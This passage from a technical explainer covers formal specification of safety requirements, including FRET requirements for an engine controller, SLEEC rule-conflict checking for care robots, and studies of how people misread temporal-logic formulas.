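The researchers recorded the answers as child requirements, which FRET files under the original, or parent, requirement. UC5_R_1 has three children, one for each control objective. Five other parents concern control objectives and have three children each. The six about operating limits have one each, and the two about switching modes have two each. In total, there are 14 parents and 28 children, or 42 formal requirements.

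The last two parent requirements show how much meaning a placeholder version can lose. The English version requires the controller to "appropriately switch" between its normal mode and its surge and stall mode. The FRETish version requires it to change to one mode or the other, so the formula permits a switch in the wrong direction. Only the child requirements specify when each switch is due. They compare the commanded speed of the low-pressure spool, one of the engine's rotating shafts, with its measured speed. The engineers also insisted on separate rules for differences caused by the pilot and those with an outside cause, even though the controller must switch in both cases.

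The partner found the result much clearer than the original English and said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. The researchers report that they had at first misunderstood some of the text. They also say that much of the new detail came from conversation and was not in any document, so a program that translated the 14 sentences automatically could not have supplied it.

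### One definition in many places

Eight of the 28 child requirements, including all three children of UC5_R_1, contain the full definition of a sensor fault. That definition changed during the project. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Refactoring FRETish Requirements* that such a change means editing all eight by hand, and missing one leaves the project with two definitions of the same phrase.

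In *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022) used a technique from programming to remove repeated definitions. They moved each one into a requirement of its own and let the other requirements refer to it by name. This cut the written-out definitions from 132 to 9 and the requirements from 42 to 39. They then used another program to compare the old and new formulas. Of the 30 requirements they compared, 24 had kept their meaning exactly and 6 had become stricter, because a child requirement that used to cover one control objective now covered all three. The comparison could not have found a mistake inside a definition, because the researchers had first replaced the detailed terms with true/false variables.

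FRET lets a user file any requirement under any other and does not check that the child requirements together imply the parent. The 2021 study suggests treating the link as refinement, which means the detailed version must not allow anything the abstract version forbids. For "sensor faults", this means stating that the placeholder is true exactly when one of the three comparisons is true. The researchers wrote statements of this kind but left the proofs for later.

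### What exact wording can still hide

A FRETish sentence has one meaning, but a reader may take it to mean something else. For example, if the timing field is empty, FRET defaults to "eventually". All 14 parent requirements leave it empty, including UC5_R_3, which requires the engine to respect limits such as the maximum shaft speed when a sensor is faulty. Its formula therefore allows the shaft to run too fast for an hour, as long as it later comes back within the limit. The requirement looks like a safety property but is a liveness property, so no finite recording could prove that the engine had broken it.

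The warehouse robot example shows how weak the default can be. "The robot shall satisfy (moving => d >= 0.5)" omits the word "always", so a robot that stands still even once complies, however closely it passes people at other times.

In the engine project, the child requirement of UC5_R_3 corrects the fault. Its "until" clause requires a safe shaft speed at every moment from the trigger to the stopping condition. It requires nothing outside that interval, and none of the 14 requirements limits the shaft speed when the engine is healthy, though presumably other documents do.

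The next two points come from comparing the project's published test cases with its published formulas. They are not the project's own findings, and the teams may have settled both in conversation.

The first concerns "sensor faults". Test case 1 describes a sensor whose reading deviates "at most" R% from its nominal value, while the formula describes a reading that deviates by more than R. If the nominal value is 100 and R is 5, the test case covers readings from 95 to 105 and the formula covers everything else. An engine could pass that test without the requirement ever applying. The test case requires the controller to cope with small errors, while the formula requires it to settle the thrust on time however wrong the sensor is, which may be impossible. The description in Luckcuck and colleagues agrees with the formula, but the test case may be closer to what an engine designer would promise.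 A domain expert could settle this if asked how far off a reading may be before the control objectives no longer apply. A smaller mismatch is that R is a percentage in the test case, but the formula adds it to the nominal value as if both were in the same units.

The second point concerns the switch into surge and stall prevention, which the controller must make when the surge indicator comes on. In one test case, a change in the pilot's input causes the indicator to come on. In another, something else does. The formulas express these conditions as pilotInput => surgeStallAvoidance and !pilotInput => surgeStallAvoidance, where ! means "not". In everyday use, an arrow from one event to another suggests that the first causes the second. In logic, "p implies q" is false only if p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false.

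| Pilot input | Surge indicator | Pilot's rule applies | Other rule applies | Test cases call for a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | off | no | yes | no |
| no | on | yes | yes | yes |
| no | off | yes | no | no |

At least one of the rules applies in every row. Once the spool speed is far enough from its commanded value, the formulas require the controller to switch modes whether the indicator is on or off. The two rules for returning to normal have the same form, so read literally, they return the controller to its normal mode even with the indicator still on, provided the speed difference is small enough. Replacing each arrow with "and" would make the formulas match the test cases.

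Farrell and colleagues do point out a related problem with the equals sign. In UC5_R_1.1, the condition includes observedThrust = V1 and the response includes observedThrust = V2. They meant the second as an update that changes the thrust to V2, and they warn that this is not obvious and may matter when translating the requirement for another tool. Temporal logic has no updates, only statements that are true or false at a given moment. An "until" response has to hold from the trigger onwards, so the formula, read literally, requires the thrust to have its old and new values at the same instant.

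The engineers checked the child requirements for errors and omissions, but these discrepancies remained in the published version even though the requirements were written in readable sentences. An expert can answer the question without knowing what an arrow means in logic if it is presented as a list of concrete situations, such as the four rows above.

### The same language on other machines

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, compare the engine with three other machines whose requirements they helped to write in FRETish:

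| Machine | Formal requirements | Main source | With a scope | Timing omitted or "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine controller | 42 | English requirements, test cases, meetings | 4 | 14 |
| Lung ventilator | 121 | A published case-study document | 72 | 22 |
| Inspection rover | 28 | A hazard analysis | 0 | 13 |
| Arm for grasping space debris | 20 | A nearly finished system and its developers | 0 | 17 |

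The form of the requirements depends on the machine. A ventilator moves through a fixed series of modes, such as start-up and self-test, so most of its requirements name a mode. The rover's requirements mostly state what a component must do in any mode. About three in ten of all 211 requirements rely on "eventually". This is right for some requirements, such as that the arm grasp the debris at some point, but usually wrong for a limit. The counts do not separate correct uses from incorrect ones.

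The ventilator team considered 142 requirements and could not express all of them in FRETish. The language cannot express "for every sensor" or "there is a path", for example, so the engine and rover teams both had to work around this. The grasping team derived monitors from their requirements, ran the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed, and found errors in the requirements themselves.

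In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, a NASA team including Pressburger and Katis started from diagrams, with no English requirements, of an electric aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on wings. They wrote 53 requirements over eight months of part-time work, meeting regularly with the controls researchers. They also used FRET to check realizability, which is whether any controller could satisfy all the requirements whatever its surroundings do. When the requirements are realizable, FRET can show an example run.

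In one of the first example runs, the aircraft switched from its wings to its rotors alone at 120 knots, although it should do this at 20 knots or less. The team had written rules for leaving each mode but none for staying in it. When they added the missing rules, they found that a FRETish condition introduced by "when", "if" or "upon" triggers the response only at the moment it becomes true, or at the start of the scope if it is already true. The condition does not keep requiring the response while it remains true, so the warehouse rule "upon person_near the robot shall immediately satisfy braking" would let the robot release its brake an instant later, with the person still in front of it. In hazard analysis, this is a command of the wrong duration. Mavridou and colleagues have since added the keyword "whenever", which requires the response at every moment the condition is true.

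The team then required the aircraft to reach hover mode within 10 time steps, starting at 120 knots and changing speed by at most 10 knots per step. The check found this impossible because slowing to 20 knots takes 10 steps and changing mode takes one more. With 11 steps it was possible. Next they added winds of up to 30 knots and expected the check to fail, because a strong tailwind should keep the ground speed above the limit, but it succeeded. In the example run, the aircraft met the limit by flying backwards. The original diagram did not rule this out, and the people who knew the aircraft had never needed to say that it does not cruise backwards. After the team prohibited negative airspeed, they had to lower the assumed wind to 20 knots and allow 13 steps.

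Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, started from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people to dress. They turned 146 requirements into 117 distinct FRETish ones in ten weeks, using about ten hours of discussion with a domain expert. The total fell because several hazards led to the same rule, although some sentences contained more than one rule. For example, they split a requirement to "respond appropriately" when a garment will not move into two requirements: to pause at once, and to tell the user and ask for instructions before continuing. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. These numbers come from the expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, so they are reliable only to the extent that the laboratory resembles a user's home.

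### What carries over to a learned controller

All of these are experience reports. None compares FRET with another method, such as giving the same experts the same ten hours with plain English and a colleague who repeatedly asks them to clarify what they mean. The engine study therefore shows that its process brought out missing details, but not that the language was responsible. The researchers were assessing their own work, and the partner's favourable comments came from people who already used formal tools. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically record how many points needed clarifying, so a rate can't be calculated from their study. None of the studies shows that the finished machines had fewer accidents.

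The engine controller is also a conventional design, not a learned one. The teams' method would work for a learned controller too, because the formulas describe the engine's behaviour, not the controller's internals. A neural network controlling the same engine would need the same definition of a sensor fault and the same start and stop conditions.

Checking the design against the requirements is harder to transfer to learned controllers. FRET's link to Simulink requires a model that a program can analyse, and even for the conventional engine, the researchers had trouble attaching the formulas to the model because it was so large.

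The placeholders may also be hard to define. The engineers could replace "sensor faults" with three comparisons because a sensor delivers a number. In the warehouse rule, person_near depends on how a trained detector classifies a laser scan, and no one can write out the comparisons that distinguish a person from other shapes. If the detector misses someone, person_near stays false, the rule does not trigger, and a monitor that relies on the same detector reports that the robot obeyed the rule.

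## Resolving conflicts between the rules of different stakeholders

Two requirements can each be reasonable and precise but impossible to obey together. In the warehouse, a fire officer wants the robot to clear the escape route when the alarm sounds, while the pickers want it never to move within half a metre of a person. During an evacuation people crowd around the robot, so it must either block their way or move too close to them. Because the rules came from separate interviews, the conflict may go unnoticed until an evacuation.

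Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto and elsewhere have developed a method for finding conflicts between rules and resolving them with the people who wrote the rules. They call these SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial on the method, from eliciting the rules to checking a design against the finished set.

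### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain the early steps with a robot that helps people dress at home. A group of users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers starts from a principle, such as respect for autonomy. Engineers can't program that principle directly, so the group chooses a concrete proxy for it, such as following the user's instructions or asking for assent. The group then matches each proxy to something the robot can do. Voice recognition lets the robot take instructions, so one preliminary rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

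The group then looks for ways the rule could do harm. A user might give the order while undressed, and obeying it would expose them to people in the street. The group keeps the rule but adds a defeater, a circumstance in which the rule does not apply or a different response is needed. The robot now opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why.

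A defeater can raise new concerns, so the group repeats the process. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) mentions a patient with claustrophobia who insists on open curtains while dressing. The defeater just added would override that patient's wishes.

Stakeholders write the finished rules in a restricted English that resembles FRETish:

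`when trigger and condition then response within time unless defeater then other response`

Triggers and responses are events, which happen at an instant. Conditions and defeaters depend on measures, such as whether the user is undressed, which the robot can read at any time. Only the trigger and the response are required.

A rule can have several defeaters, and the last one that is true takes precedence. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) quotes a rule for DAISY, a system that guides patients through triage in a hospital emergency department. Under this rule, DAISY must not examine patients of a certain religion, unless the user directs otherwise, unless there is a medical emergency. The rule takes account of culture, autonomy and medical need in turn. Neither defeater names another response, so in an emergency the rule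 no longer applies, and a different rule has to require the examination.

### Four faults a program can find

Some recordings of a robot's behaviour obey every rule in a set, and others break at least one. N-Check, the method that Feng, Townsend and colleagues introduced, defines four faults in terms of the recordings that obey every rule:

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | After some possible sequence of events, nothing the robot does can obey every rule | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request; do not open them within 40 minutes of a request |
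| Redundancy | Removing a rule would permit nothing new | "Open within 30 minutes of a request" adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent | The stakeholders want a call within 1 minute of a smoke alarm, but the rule allows 5 |
| Over-restriction | The robot cannot obey every rule and also do something the stakeholders want | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but the stakeholders want it to stay with the person for 30 |

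The smoke alarm example comes from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes a newer version of the program that carries out the checks. In the last row, the robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so no schedule gives the person the full half hour.

The two curtain rules in the first row clash every time someone makes a request, and a careful reader would notice. Other conflicts arise only in particular circumstances. To find them, the program translates the rules into logic and searches for a moment when one rule requires a response by a deadline but other rules forbid that response throughout the remaining time. The search can find nothing even when rules conflict, because it misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts, in which no rule blocks a response so directly.

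The program can check for conflicts and redundancies using the rules alone. Before it can check for the other two faults, someone must list what the robot should never do or must remain able to do, and the program checks only the listed items.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments who live at home. Its makers chose its tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps to cook a pasta dish and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

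- R2: When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: When the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes.

R2 protects the household from fire. R3 sends help after a fall but respects a person who does not want it.

Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and does not assent, so R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot must break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling just after minute 4, since the deadline is minute 5. An alarm at minute *a* requires a call by minute *a* + 2, so the rules conflict if *a* + 2 is at most 4, meaning the alarm sounds no more than two minutes after the fall.

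These figures follow the rules as Calinescu and colleagues list them. In their explanation, however, they write that the clash arises from an alarm within three minutes of the fall and that the ban on calling lasts three minutes. A three-minute ban would clash only with alarms in the first minute. Kolyakov and colleagues use the same example with a ten-minute ban and a five-minute deadline, which makes the dangerous period five minutes long. The fault is the same in each version, but a team that copied the wrong number would test the wrong cases.

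R3 also has a fault that does not involve a fire. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the defeater applies and the robot must wait four minutes before it may call. Even then, no rule requires it to call. The robot can therefore never send prompt help to the person who needs it most. The program can find this over-restriction once someone has written down that the robot must be able to call for an unresponsive person. The people who wrote R3 presumably had in mind someone who says "no", but the measure they chose treats silence the same way.

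Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults with a revised rule:

- R3': When the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for 1 minute.

If the person is unresponsive, the defeater no longer applies and the robot must call within four minutes. If the person refuses help and the alarm then sounds, the ban ends at minute 1 and the deadline falls at minute 2 or later, so the robot always has time to obey both rules. With this repair, the robot now needs a way to find out whether the person can respond. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained network to detect an answer.

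R3' removes both of the faults that Calinescu and colleagues describe, but a related conflict remains. They consider only an alarm that follows the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds first and the person falls 90 seconds later, before the robot has called. R2 then requires the call within 30 seconds, but R3' forbids it for 60 seconds if the person is responsive and refuses. Under the same conditions, any alarm between one and two minutes before the fall causes this conflict.

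### One minute of autonomy

Any ban shorter than two minutes would have removed the original clash, and so would several other changes:

| Repair to R2 and R3 | Clash that remains if the person refuses and the robot has not yet called | Whose interest gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the ban to 1 minute | Alarm 1 to 2 minutes before the fall | Anyone who refuses help after a fall |
| Allow 5 minutes for the fire call | Alarm 1 to 5 minutes before the fall | Everyone in the building during a fire |
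| Let a smoke alarm cancel the ban | None | Anyone who refuses help while an alarm is sounding |
| Remove the ban | None | Anyone who refuses help after a fall |

A solver can fill in the middle column. It cannot rank the rows, because the right-hand column concerns what people owe each other.

The published repair shortens the ban for every fall, although very few falls coincide with a smoke alarm. The robot must now respect a person's "no" for one minute, instead of four under R3. After that minute, R3' neither requires nor forbids a call. A robot could therefore obey R3' by calling an ambulance at 61 seconds over the person's repeated objections, or by never calling one for someone who says "no" because of a head injury. The one-minute limit comes from the need to fit around a fire rule, but how long a refusal should count, and whether it should count at all from a person who may be confused,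 are questions about autonomy.

The third repair confines the loss to the rare case, but in a home where a robot helps with the cooking, burnt food may set off the alarm. Calinescu and colleagues adopt something like this repair when they describe the robot's runtime guardrail, a monitor that can block a call. They let a smoke alarm override the ban, but R3' doesn't include that exception. In their description, the guardrail also blocks the call unless the person assents, with no test for whether the person is responsive. An engineer who followed the description literally would bring back the fault with the unconscious person.

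A robot may violate its rules even when they are consistent. Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which engineers made the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. A program checked a model of that design against R3 and found a run in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons that task after three minutes, then takes two more to register the person's assent and call, missing the deadline by a minute.

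### Nine rule sets and their faults

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tested N-Check on 233 requirements from nine projects, including ALMI, the dressing robot, DAISY, a drone that treats diseased trees and a car that makes way for emergency vehicles. The rules came from eight people: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in teams of two to five and reviewed their rules by hand before the test. The developers of N-Check then met each team once to go through the program's findings, and the team decided which were real problems.

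The abstract reports 62 issues. The detailed results add up to 68 that the teams accepted and 6 that they dismissed, while the record of repairs covers 63, and Kolyakov and colleagues later gave 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The accepted issues break down as follows:

| Fault | Accepted issues |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency | 38 |
| Conflict in particular circumstances | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
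| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | 0 |

The count of zero is probably due to the review by hand. The 20 conflicts are better evidence for the program because they remained after that review. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of 20 or more measures, so it was hard to spot by reading.

The teams repaired the faults mostly by adding rules. Additions made up 60% of their rule changes, refinements 23%, deletions 10% and merges 7%. The emergency-vehicle project began with 19 rules and gained 20. In a longer rule set, more rules can conflict with each other, so a team has to rerun the check after each round of repairs.

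All eight writers were also co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from N-Check's developers, but the developers still ran the sessions, and no comparison group looked for the same faults without N-Check. None of the writers took part as a patient, a carer or a driver. The study shows that N-Check finds logical faults that careful people miss. It is weak evidence about conflict between stakeholders, because colleagues on a joint project have little reason to refuse to compromise.

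Kolyakov and colleagues later simplified the program's reports, which had listed every measure at every moment, and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person worked faster with the new reports than with the old ones, but used the two versions on different problems. On the ALMI conflict, the doctor, using the old reports, finished sooner than both people using the new ones. Four people are too few to separate the effect of the reports from differences in skill.

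### Conflicts hidden in the words

A solver treats the names in a rule as arbitrary labels. Suppose that when a robot's battery is low, one rule requires it to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person can see that the robot can't usefully do both at the same time, but the solver treats MuteNotifications and SendUserWarning as unrelated events.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues used a language model to supply the missing connections. Their program gives the model the names of all the events and measures and asks which pairs contradict each other, imply each other or must happen in a certain order. A filter then removes answers that are inconsistent with one another, and stakeholders accept or reject the rest. Across the same nine projects, the model proposed 103 relations. A majority of the reviewers, who were again co-authors, judged 53 of them correct.

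With those 53 relations added, the check found 13 new faults, 9 of them in DAISY. Seven of the 13 were redundancies. The other six were rules that nobody could trigger without breaking another rule, a kind of conflict the earlier study had not found in any project. That earlier result held only when the meanings of the labels were ignored.

About half of the proposals were wrong, so human review is essential. The review took only 4 to 30 minutes per project. The study does not measure how many true relations the model missed, and a conflict stays hidden if the model misses the relation behind it.

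In another experiment, two pairs of people wrote rules for a lung-disease app and a robot that supports people with dementia. One pair worked without guidance and wrote 19 rules for the app, with no conflicts. The other pair followed the steps from principle to rule but checked their work by hand, and wrote 57 rules for the robot, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped projects and used the full method with automatic checks. They ended with 28 and 26 rules and no remaining faults, though the work took at least twice as long as the structured approach alone. With only two pairs and two projects, the differences may come from the people or the projects rather than the method. The pattern still makes sense, because a group that considers more principles writes more rules, and more of them conflict. A set of rules may therefore have no conflicts only because the group left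 something out.

### What the logic leaves open

Once stakeholders know that two rules conflict, they have to decide which should take priority. Townsend and colleagues ask them to judge which principle matters more in the setting and to rate each rule's impact as high, moderate or low. This works well for the curtains, because nearly everyone would put the user's privacy first and few would mind the delay. It works less well for the person on the floor, because a daughter may want the robot to call for help at once, while her father may fear an ambulance more than spending the night there. Both understand the facts and the rules, so further explanation won't resolve their disagreement.

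Someone must then have the authority to decide, and the method does not specify who. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and call for ways for stakeholders to negotiate an agreed order of values and for formal criteria for when to stop. The choice of participants matters as much here as in hazard analysis, because a panel that includes no one who has refused an ambulance may consider one minute ample time.

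The person who lives with the robot could make part of the decision. The rule language allows a time limit to be a measure instead of a fixed number, so R3' could use a delay that each user chooses in advance. The father could choose ten minutes, and the daughter could choose no delay in her own home. This would keep a few experts from setting one delay for every household, though the panel would still have to set a default and perhaps a maximum. It would not help someone whose impairment casts doubt on their ability to make the choice.

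Logic cannot show that a rule set is complete. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater. Their process ends when nobody raises a new concern, which depends on who is present and how tired they are. The check for insufficiency has the same limit, since it tests the rules only against concerns that somebody has written down. For ALMI, the group had to think of an unconscious person before the program could show that following R3 would mean abandoning one.

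### When the answer is not to build it

Calinescu and colleagues would cancel a project if the stakeholders can't agree on the rules, if a necessary capability is impossible or too expensive, or if the robot is no longer useful once its objectionable features are removed. They regard cancellation as a positive outcome because it keeps a machine that would violate people's norms out of use and may reveal gaps in regulation or technology. Their view has some merit, because a team that must deliver a robot whatever happens will be tempted to settle a disagreement by picking a number that makes the conflict disappear.

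But cancelling a care robot can harm its users. A person who lives alone and falls may then lie on the floor with nobody to call, which is worse than living with a robot whose waiting time some of the panel disliked. The fair comparison is between the robot and the care its users would otherwise receive, but the process has no step for this. Ending the project when stakeholders disagree also gives a veto to whoever is least willing to compromise, including people who would never have to live with the result. And if only conscientious developers follow the process, cancelling their robot may leave the market to one whose makers never consulted stakeholders.

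Townsend and colleagues are more accepting of disagreement, although the two papers share three authors. They say that a lack of consensus is not a failure, and that a group that can't resolve a conflict should agree on a policy for proceeding anyway. The two positions are compatible if a group cancels its project only when no such policy is acceptable either. Neither paper explains how a group would recognise that point, and the N-Check study offers no example, since none of its nine projects was cancelled.

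## Checking that the formula says what was meant

A formula can be precise and consistent with every other rule in its set, yet still describe the wrong behaviour. Experiments suggest that the obvious check, showing people the formula or an English version of it and asking whether it is right, works badly.

### Can people tell a right formula from a wrong one?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance, with time limits on its operators. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. Each case showed the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid and the rules for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by bringing a flag home while avoiding the red agents, which stand still. The rules appeared as a raw formula, indented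 English text or a decision tree.

Participants chose between three answers: every plan that follows the rules wins, no plan can follow the rules, or some plan that follows the rules loses. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, but a person could score about 50% without reading the rules by always answering "every plan wins", because that was the correct answer for half of the cases in the pool.

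The participants leaned towards that answer. They did well on rules that guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right on rules that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. This habit is dangerous in a safety review, because a faulty rule usually permits plenty of good behaviour as well as bad.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (the correlation with the score was 0.28), but the 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the English text to the other formats but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the main difficulty. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, and found that none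 had tested the claim on people.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *STL*, tried to improve the result by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten sets of rules for an agent that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. One group only gave answers. The other two also had to support each answer by drawing three winning routes to approve the rules or one losing route to reject them. For one of these two groups, a monitor checked that each route obeyed the rules.

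| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This test had only two answers, so guessing would score 50%, and participants beat that by about 15 points. Participants in the earlier experiment scored 45%, which was about 12 points better than guessing. Roughly 15 people were left in each group after exclusions, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of perhaps 15 points, and drawing routes may still help a little.

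The routes participants drew show why examples alone are not enough. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to follow. When the rules were faulty, people who wrongly approved them had drawn permitted routes more often than people who rightly rejected them. Three permitted routes that win can therefore reassure a reviewer about rules that also allow a loss. To find a fault in a safety rule, a reviewer has to look for the worst behaviour it permits. One participant did this: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

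Both experiments used an invented game in a single session, and neither recruited experts in the task. A foreman reviewing rules for his own aisles might do better, because he can picture what goes wrong there.

### Two mistakes with lights

Predicting everything a formula permits is demanding. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied simpler tasks using linear temporal logic (LTL), in which time advances in steps. They ran four rounds of surveys with students at Brown University and researchers from elsewhere. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out.

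When translating LTL formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% of their answers wrong, and the 29 researchers, all of whom had seen LTL before, got 15% wrong. Both groups made more errors when translating English into formulas, which is the step that matters most for a specification. Students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". A similar mistake occurs in reading. One question asked for the meaning of Red → X X X Red, where X means "at the next step". Several people took it to mean that whenever the red light is on, it is on again three steps later. Consider this trace, in which the last state repeats forever:

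| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | off | off |

The light is on at step 2 and off at step 5, so the trace breaks the rule these readers had in mind. But it satisfies the formula, because a formula without "always" applies only to step 1, when the light is off. In the same way, "person_near → braking" without □ applies only to the first instant of a recording. If nobody is near the robot at that instant, the recording satisfies the formula no matter what the robot does afterward.

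Another question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. A frequent wrong answer was ◇(Red ∧ X □ ¬Red), which reads naturally as "at some point the light is on, and from then on it is off". This trace shows the fault:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | on | off |

The light comes on twice, but the formula is true because the light is on at step 3 and off at every later step. "Eventually" can refer to any step, but the writers assumed it meant the first step at which the light is on. The formula ¬Red U (Red ∧ X □ ¬Red) corrects this by also requiring the light to be off at every step before the one that satisfies Red ∧ X □ ¬Red. Twelve students in one round made this mistake, and answers from four of the researchers show the same assumption.

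People also misunderstood "until". In one round, 9 of 11 students thought "x until y" could hold even if y never happened. On that reading, a robot that must brake until it has stopped could brake forever without stopping. Greenman and colleagues also report that people wrote (□ Red) U ¬Red for a light that stays on until it goes off. They mistakenly call this formula unsatisfiable. It is true if the light is off at the first step, because "until" then requires nothing more.

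The survey questions were abstract, and participants worked without a solver. Greenman and colleagues warn that a solver would not catch every misunderstanding, because the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way.

### English with a fixed meaning

Restricted English such as FRETish avoids the symbols, but readers may still attach their own meaning to its sentences. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues at the University of Freiburg measured how often this happens with HanforPL, a similar language of sentence patterns. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, they asked engineers and computer scientists 68 yes/no questions. Each question gave a sentence and a timing diagram, and asked whether the behaviour shown fulfilled the sentence. A program had worked out the correct answers.

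The 26 people with no training in the language were right 75% of the time, and the 10 with some training 79%. Guessing would score 50%. People with more experience in formal logic scored much higher (a correlation of 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering made no significant difference. The survey concentrated on awkward cases, so accuracy on everyday requirements may well be higher.

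A few phrases caused most of the errors:

| Phrase | Situation in the diagram | Formal answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R is already true at the start | This does not count as becoming satisfied | 11% to 17% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | R and S are true at the same time | Fulfilled | 47% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S is also true at a time when R is not | Fulfilled | 64% |

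In the case with 11% to 17%, nearly everyone gave the same wrong answer, apparently because most readers assumed that R had been false before the diagram began. FRETish does treat a condition that is true at the start as a trigger, so two languages that both look like plain English differ on the case that readers find hardest.

Better presentation can help with narrower tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface for making formal queries about a trained driving agent's behaviour. People with no training in logic handled them well, although some confused "behind" with "in front of" and several ignored the constraints on a query. Their task, asking to see one kind of behaviour, is easier than predicting every behaviour that a rule allows.

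Shorter formulas are also easier to understand. In an experiment with 181 participants, Ilia Shevrin and Shahar Maoz found that removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that most improved people's understanding of logical formulas (summarised in *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues' report of a September 2025 seminar). The formulas had no temporal operators, so the result does not show how to make "until" clearer.

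### Testing "if a person is near, the robot eventually stops"

The team can ask the foreman to judge concrete behaviours instead of reading a formula, then evaluate the formula on the same behaviours and look for disagreements. He should answer before he learns the formula's result, since people tend to approve what they are shown.

Suppose the team has written □(near → ◇ stopped), where "near" means inside the robot's stopping distance, 2.88 m in the earlier calculation. The foreman's answers might be these:

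| Behaviour after a person comes near | Satisfies the formula? | Acceptable to the foreman? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within a second and waits until the person has gone | yes | yes |
| The robot never stops again | no | no |
| The robot drives on and stops ten minutes later at the packing station | yes | no |
| The robot hits the person and then stops | yes | no |
| The robot stops briefly, drives on with the person still there, and parks that evening | yes | no |

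A team that tried only the top two rows would have approved the formula. The other rows are more useful because each differs from good behaviour in one respect, such as when the robot stops or how long it stays there. When a small change alters the foreman's answer but not the formula's result, it indicates which condition the formula is missing.

The team now requires the robot to stop within one second and to stay still until nobody is near. The obvious formula is □(near → ◇[0,1] (stopped U ¬near)), but it contains the trap that caught the Brown students. "Until" requires the person to leave eventually, so if someone stands beside the robot forever, the robot violates the rule by waiting patiently. The weak version of "until", written W, drops that demand:

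□(near → ◇[0,1] (stopped W ¬near))

#### Searching for bad behaviour that the formula permits

People think of only a few behaviours, so the next step is to have a solver look for others. The team asks it for a run that satisfies the new formula and in which the moving robot touches someone. One such run involves a scanner that takes a reading every 0.2 s and misses the person in every fifth reading:

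near, near, near, near, not near, near, near, near, near, not near, …

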